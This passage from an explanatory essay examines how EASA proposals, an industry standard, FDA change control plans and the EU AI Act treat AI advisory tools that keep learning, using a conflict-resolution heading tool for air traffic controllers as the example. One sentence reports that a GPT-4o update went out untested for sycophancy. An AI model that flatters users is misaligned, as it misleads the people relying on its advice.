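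The formal rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to fit these specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) says the framework is meant to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

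*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this rulemaking, lists the regulations on air traffic services and controllers' licences among those EASA intends to amend. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, names conflict detection and resolution as one of the expected uses. The second proposal matters most for a heading tool, because it would turn general principles into duties for air traffic providers. EASA did not include that proposal in the list of recent work it gave Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026.

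That account, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, does show how the agency thinks about change after approval. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect worsening performance, unexpected behaviour and *data drift*, a gradual change in the data a system receives. It also lists version control and change management among the evidence they should look for. These measures fit a cycle in which the operator notices a problem, prepares a new version and gets it accepted.

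In the same paper, EASA says it thinks an AI tool should need qualification if an approved organisation uses it in safety-related work and relies on its output without fully and independently checking it. A developer who trained a system on unchecked machine-made transcripts, as MALORCA did, might have to show that the software that produced them was fit for purpose, or pay experts to check the transcripts. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, so a developer couldn't meet the requirement just by noting that a controller sees every advisory.

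### The industry standard

Regulators seldom prescribe every test themselves. They often accept a standard that engineers from industry and government have written together. For machine learning in aviation, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been writing a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It starts with offline supervised learning.

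In 2024, the FAA said the standard under development was for learned AI, which stops learning before it enters service, and gave no completion date. The first edition would therefore help a developer get approval for a fixed version of a tool trained on controllers' recorded answers. A developer who wanted the tool to change during a shift would get little help from it, and would have to propose a method of assurance and persuade the regulator to accept it for that project.

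The FAA's procedure for this is to work out special criteria with an individual applicant, record them in an *issue paper*, and then use the experience to write general guidance. The FAA prefers to start with less critical functions and with operations where society accepts more risk, such as experimental aircraft and small drones.

### Approving changes before they happen

Medical software raises the same difficulty. A program that detects disease in scans may improve with data from the hospitals that use it, but its manufacturer might not make the improvements if each one required a new application. In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

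The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, specific enough for the manufacturer to test them;
- a protocol for making each change, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart, with instructions on how to move the probe. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a detailed protocol for future changes. The manufacturer must define how large a change must be to affect safety or effectiveness, and set the measures and pass marks for testing changes. This procedure is for approving new versions, and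 it doesn't let the software learn from each patient.

The guidance also allows for automatic changes by the software and for changes that apply only at one hospital. This comes closer to learning in operation, but each change still has to pass the evaluation in the plan. A program that retrains itself overnight, runs the agreed tests and installs the result only if it passes has made a versioned update without anyone triggering it. In 2019, the FDA described the learning software it had authorised up to then as typically "locked", meaning that it gave the same output every time for the same input.

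An air traffic provider could write a similar plan for the heading tool. The plan might allow retraining to change which safe heading the tool ranks first, but not its target separation or the kinds of conflict it handles. The data would come from corrections that a second controller had confirmed. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of simulated conflicts and a month of silent running, and the old version would stay in service if the new one failed.

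Such a plan requires the provider to make the hardest decision at the beginning, when it knows least about how the tool will go wrong. The plan could specify tests only for the faults that its writers expect. OpenAI, for example, tested its GPT-4o update for many things before release, but not for sycophancy. A fixed test set also becomes less useful with repeated use, because if developers keep adjusting versions until they pass the same 1,000 conflicts, the tool may end up fitted to those conflicts. The plan would need new cases for each release, which would mean more work for the controllers who judge them.

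Errors also spread differently in medical devices and air traffic tools. Two hospitals can run different versions of a device without affecting each other's patients. But controllers hand aircraft between neighbouring sectors all day, so a version of a tool that sends traffic along a new path in one sector changes the conditions in the next.

### Continued learning in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general law in force since August 2024, has two provisions that deal directly with systems that keep learning.

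Article 15(4) concerns *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in service must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect future inputs, and must address any loops that remain. Training the heading tool on controllers' acceptances would create such a loop, because any wrong advice they accepted would be labelled correct. Taking the labels from blind audits instead would be one way to meet the requirement.

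Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. The FDA's plans follow the same principle. The provision does not require a separate test of each change, so in principle it could cover a live update if the provider could describe beforehand how the system and its performance would change. A provider could easily do this for a preferred gap that stays between 7 and 10 miles, but would find it hard for the weights of a large network.

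Of the two provisions, only Article 15's duty to control feedback loops extends to aviation. The Act applies to most aviation systems only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law so that the authorities must take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section. Article 15 is in Section 2, but Article 43, which allows changes planned in advance, is in Section 5. A developer of air traffic tools could therefore rely on an approved plan for change only if aviation's own rules provided for one.

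An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. For an air traffic provider, the more important date is when EASA's specifications become binding, which depends on the rulemaking.

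### Frozen systems can also become unsafe

The argument for strict rules is that a fixed version is easier to assess and predict. Evidence about its performance can accumulate, and an investigator can run it again after an incident to see why it gave the advice it did. Its users can also learn where it tends to go wrong. The FAA stresses that pilots need to understand how automation works and how it fails.

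But a frozen model's record is evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous proposal in one in 100,000 conflicts. The airport then changes its arrival routes, and in the 2% of conflicts that involve the new routes, the rate rises to one in 1,000. The overall rate is now 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about one in 34,000, almost three times the old figure. The software hasn't changed, but its earlier hours in service no longer support the claim that it is safe.

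The FAA requires developers of learned AI to consider, before approval, the full range of conditions the system will meet during its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the operator handles it through the same monitoring and correction programme used for other equipment. How well this works depends on how long a correction takes. Aviation authorities publish changes to routes and procedures on a common 28-day cycle, so if approving a retrained model takes six months, six or seven sets of changes could take effect in the meantime.

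The operator has safer options than live learning while it waits. It can switch off the tool's advice for conflicts on the new routes, which removes the added risk but leaves controllers without help in unfamiliar traffic. Developers can also design the tool to read routes, waypoints and closed areas from a current database, so that the information can be updated without changing the policy. HAAWAII's speech recogniser used its list of callsigns in this way. New data can still produce advice that nobody has tested, but a person can check a database entry against the published route and can't check a changed weight this way.

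Neither option helps when the change is in how people work. If controllers gradually adopt a different way of merging arrivals, no database will record it, and the first sign may be a rise in rejected advice. Strict rules then create a safety risk of their own, because controllers keep getting advice from a model known to be out of date until the assessment is finished. This is a reason to speed up assessment, for instance by keeping standing sets of simulated conflicts and assigning reviewers in advance to judge the differences between versions. It supports live updates only if waiting would do more harm than an untested change could, and an operator who can switch the tool off can usually keep the harm from waiting small.

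Supporters of continued learning can point out that controllers also change in service. They pick up habits, learn from colleagues and adapt to new routes. Regulators manage this with licences and periodic competence checks instead of testing every change in their judgement. The FAA's suggestion of repeated certification for learning AI is similar, but the agency also warns against treating software like a person, because software fails in different ways. An examiner who watches a controller handle a few hard situations can reasonably infer how that controller will handle others, since people who can manage a complex merge rarely forget how to keep two aircraft apart. A network can lose such a basic skill through catastrophic forgetting. Periodic checks designed for people would therefore have to be much broader and more frequent to give the same assurance about a model that had changed since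 its last check.
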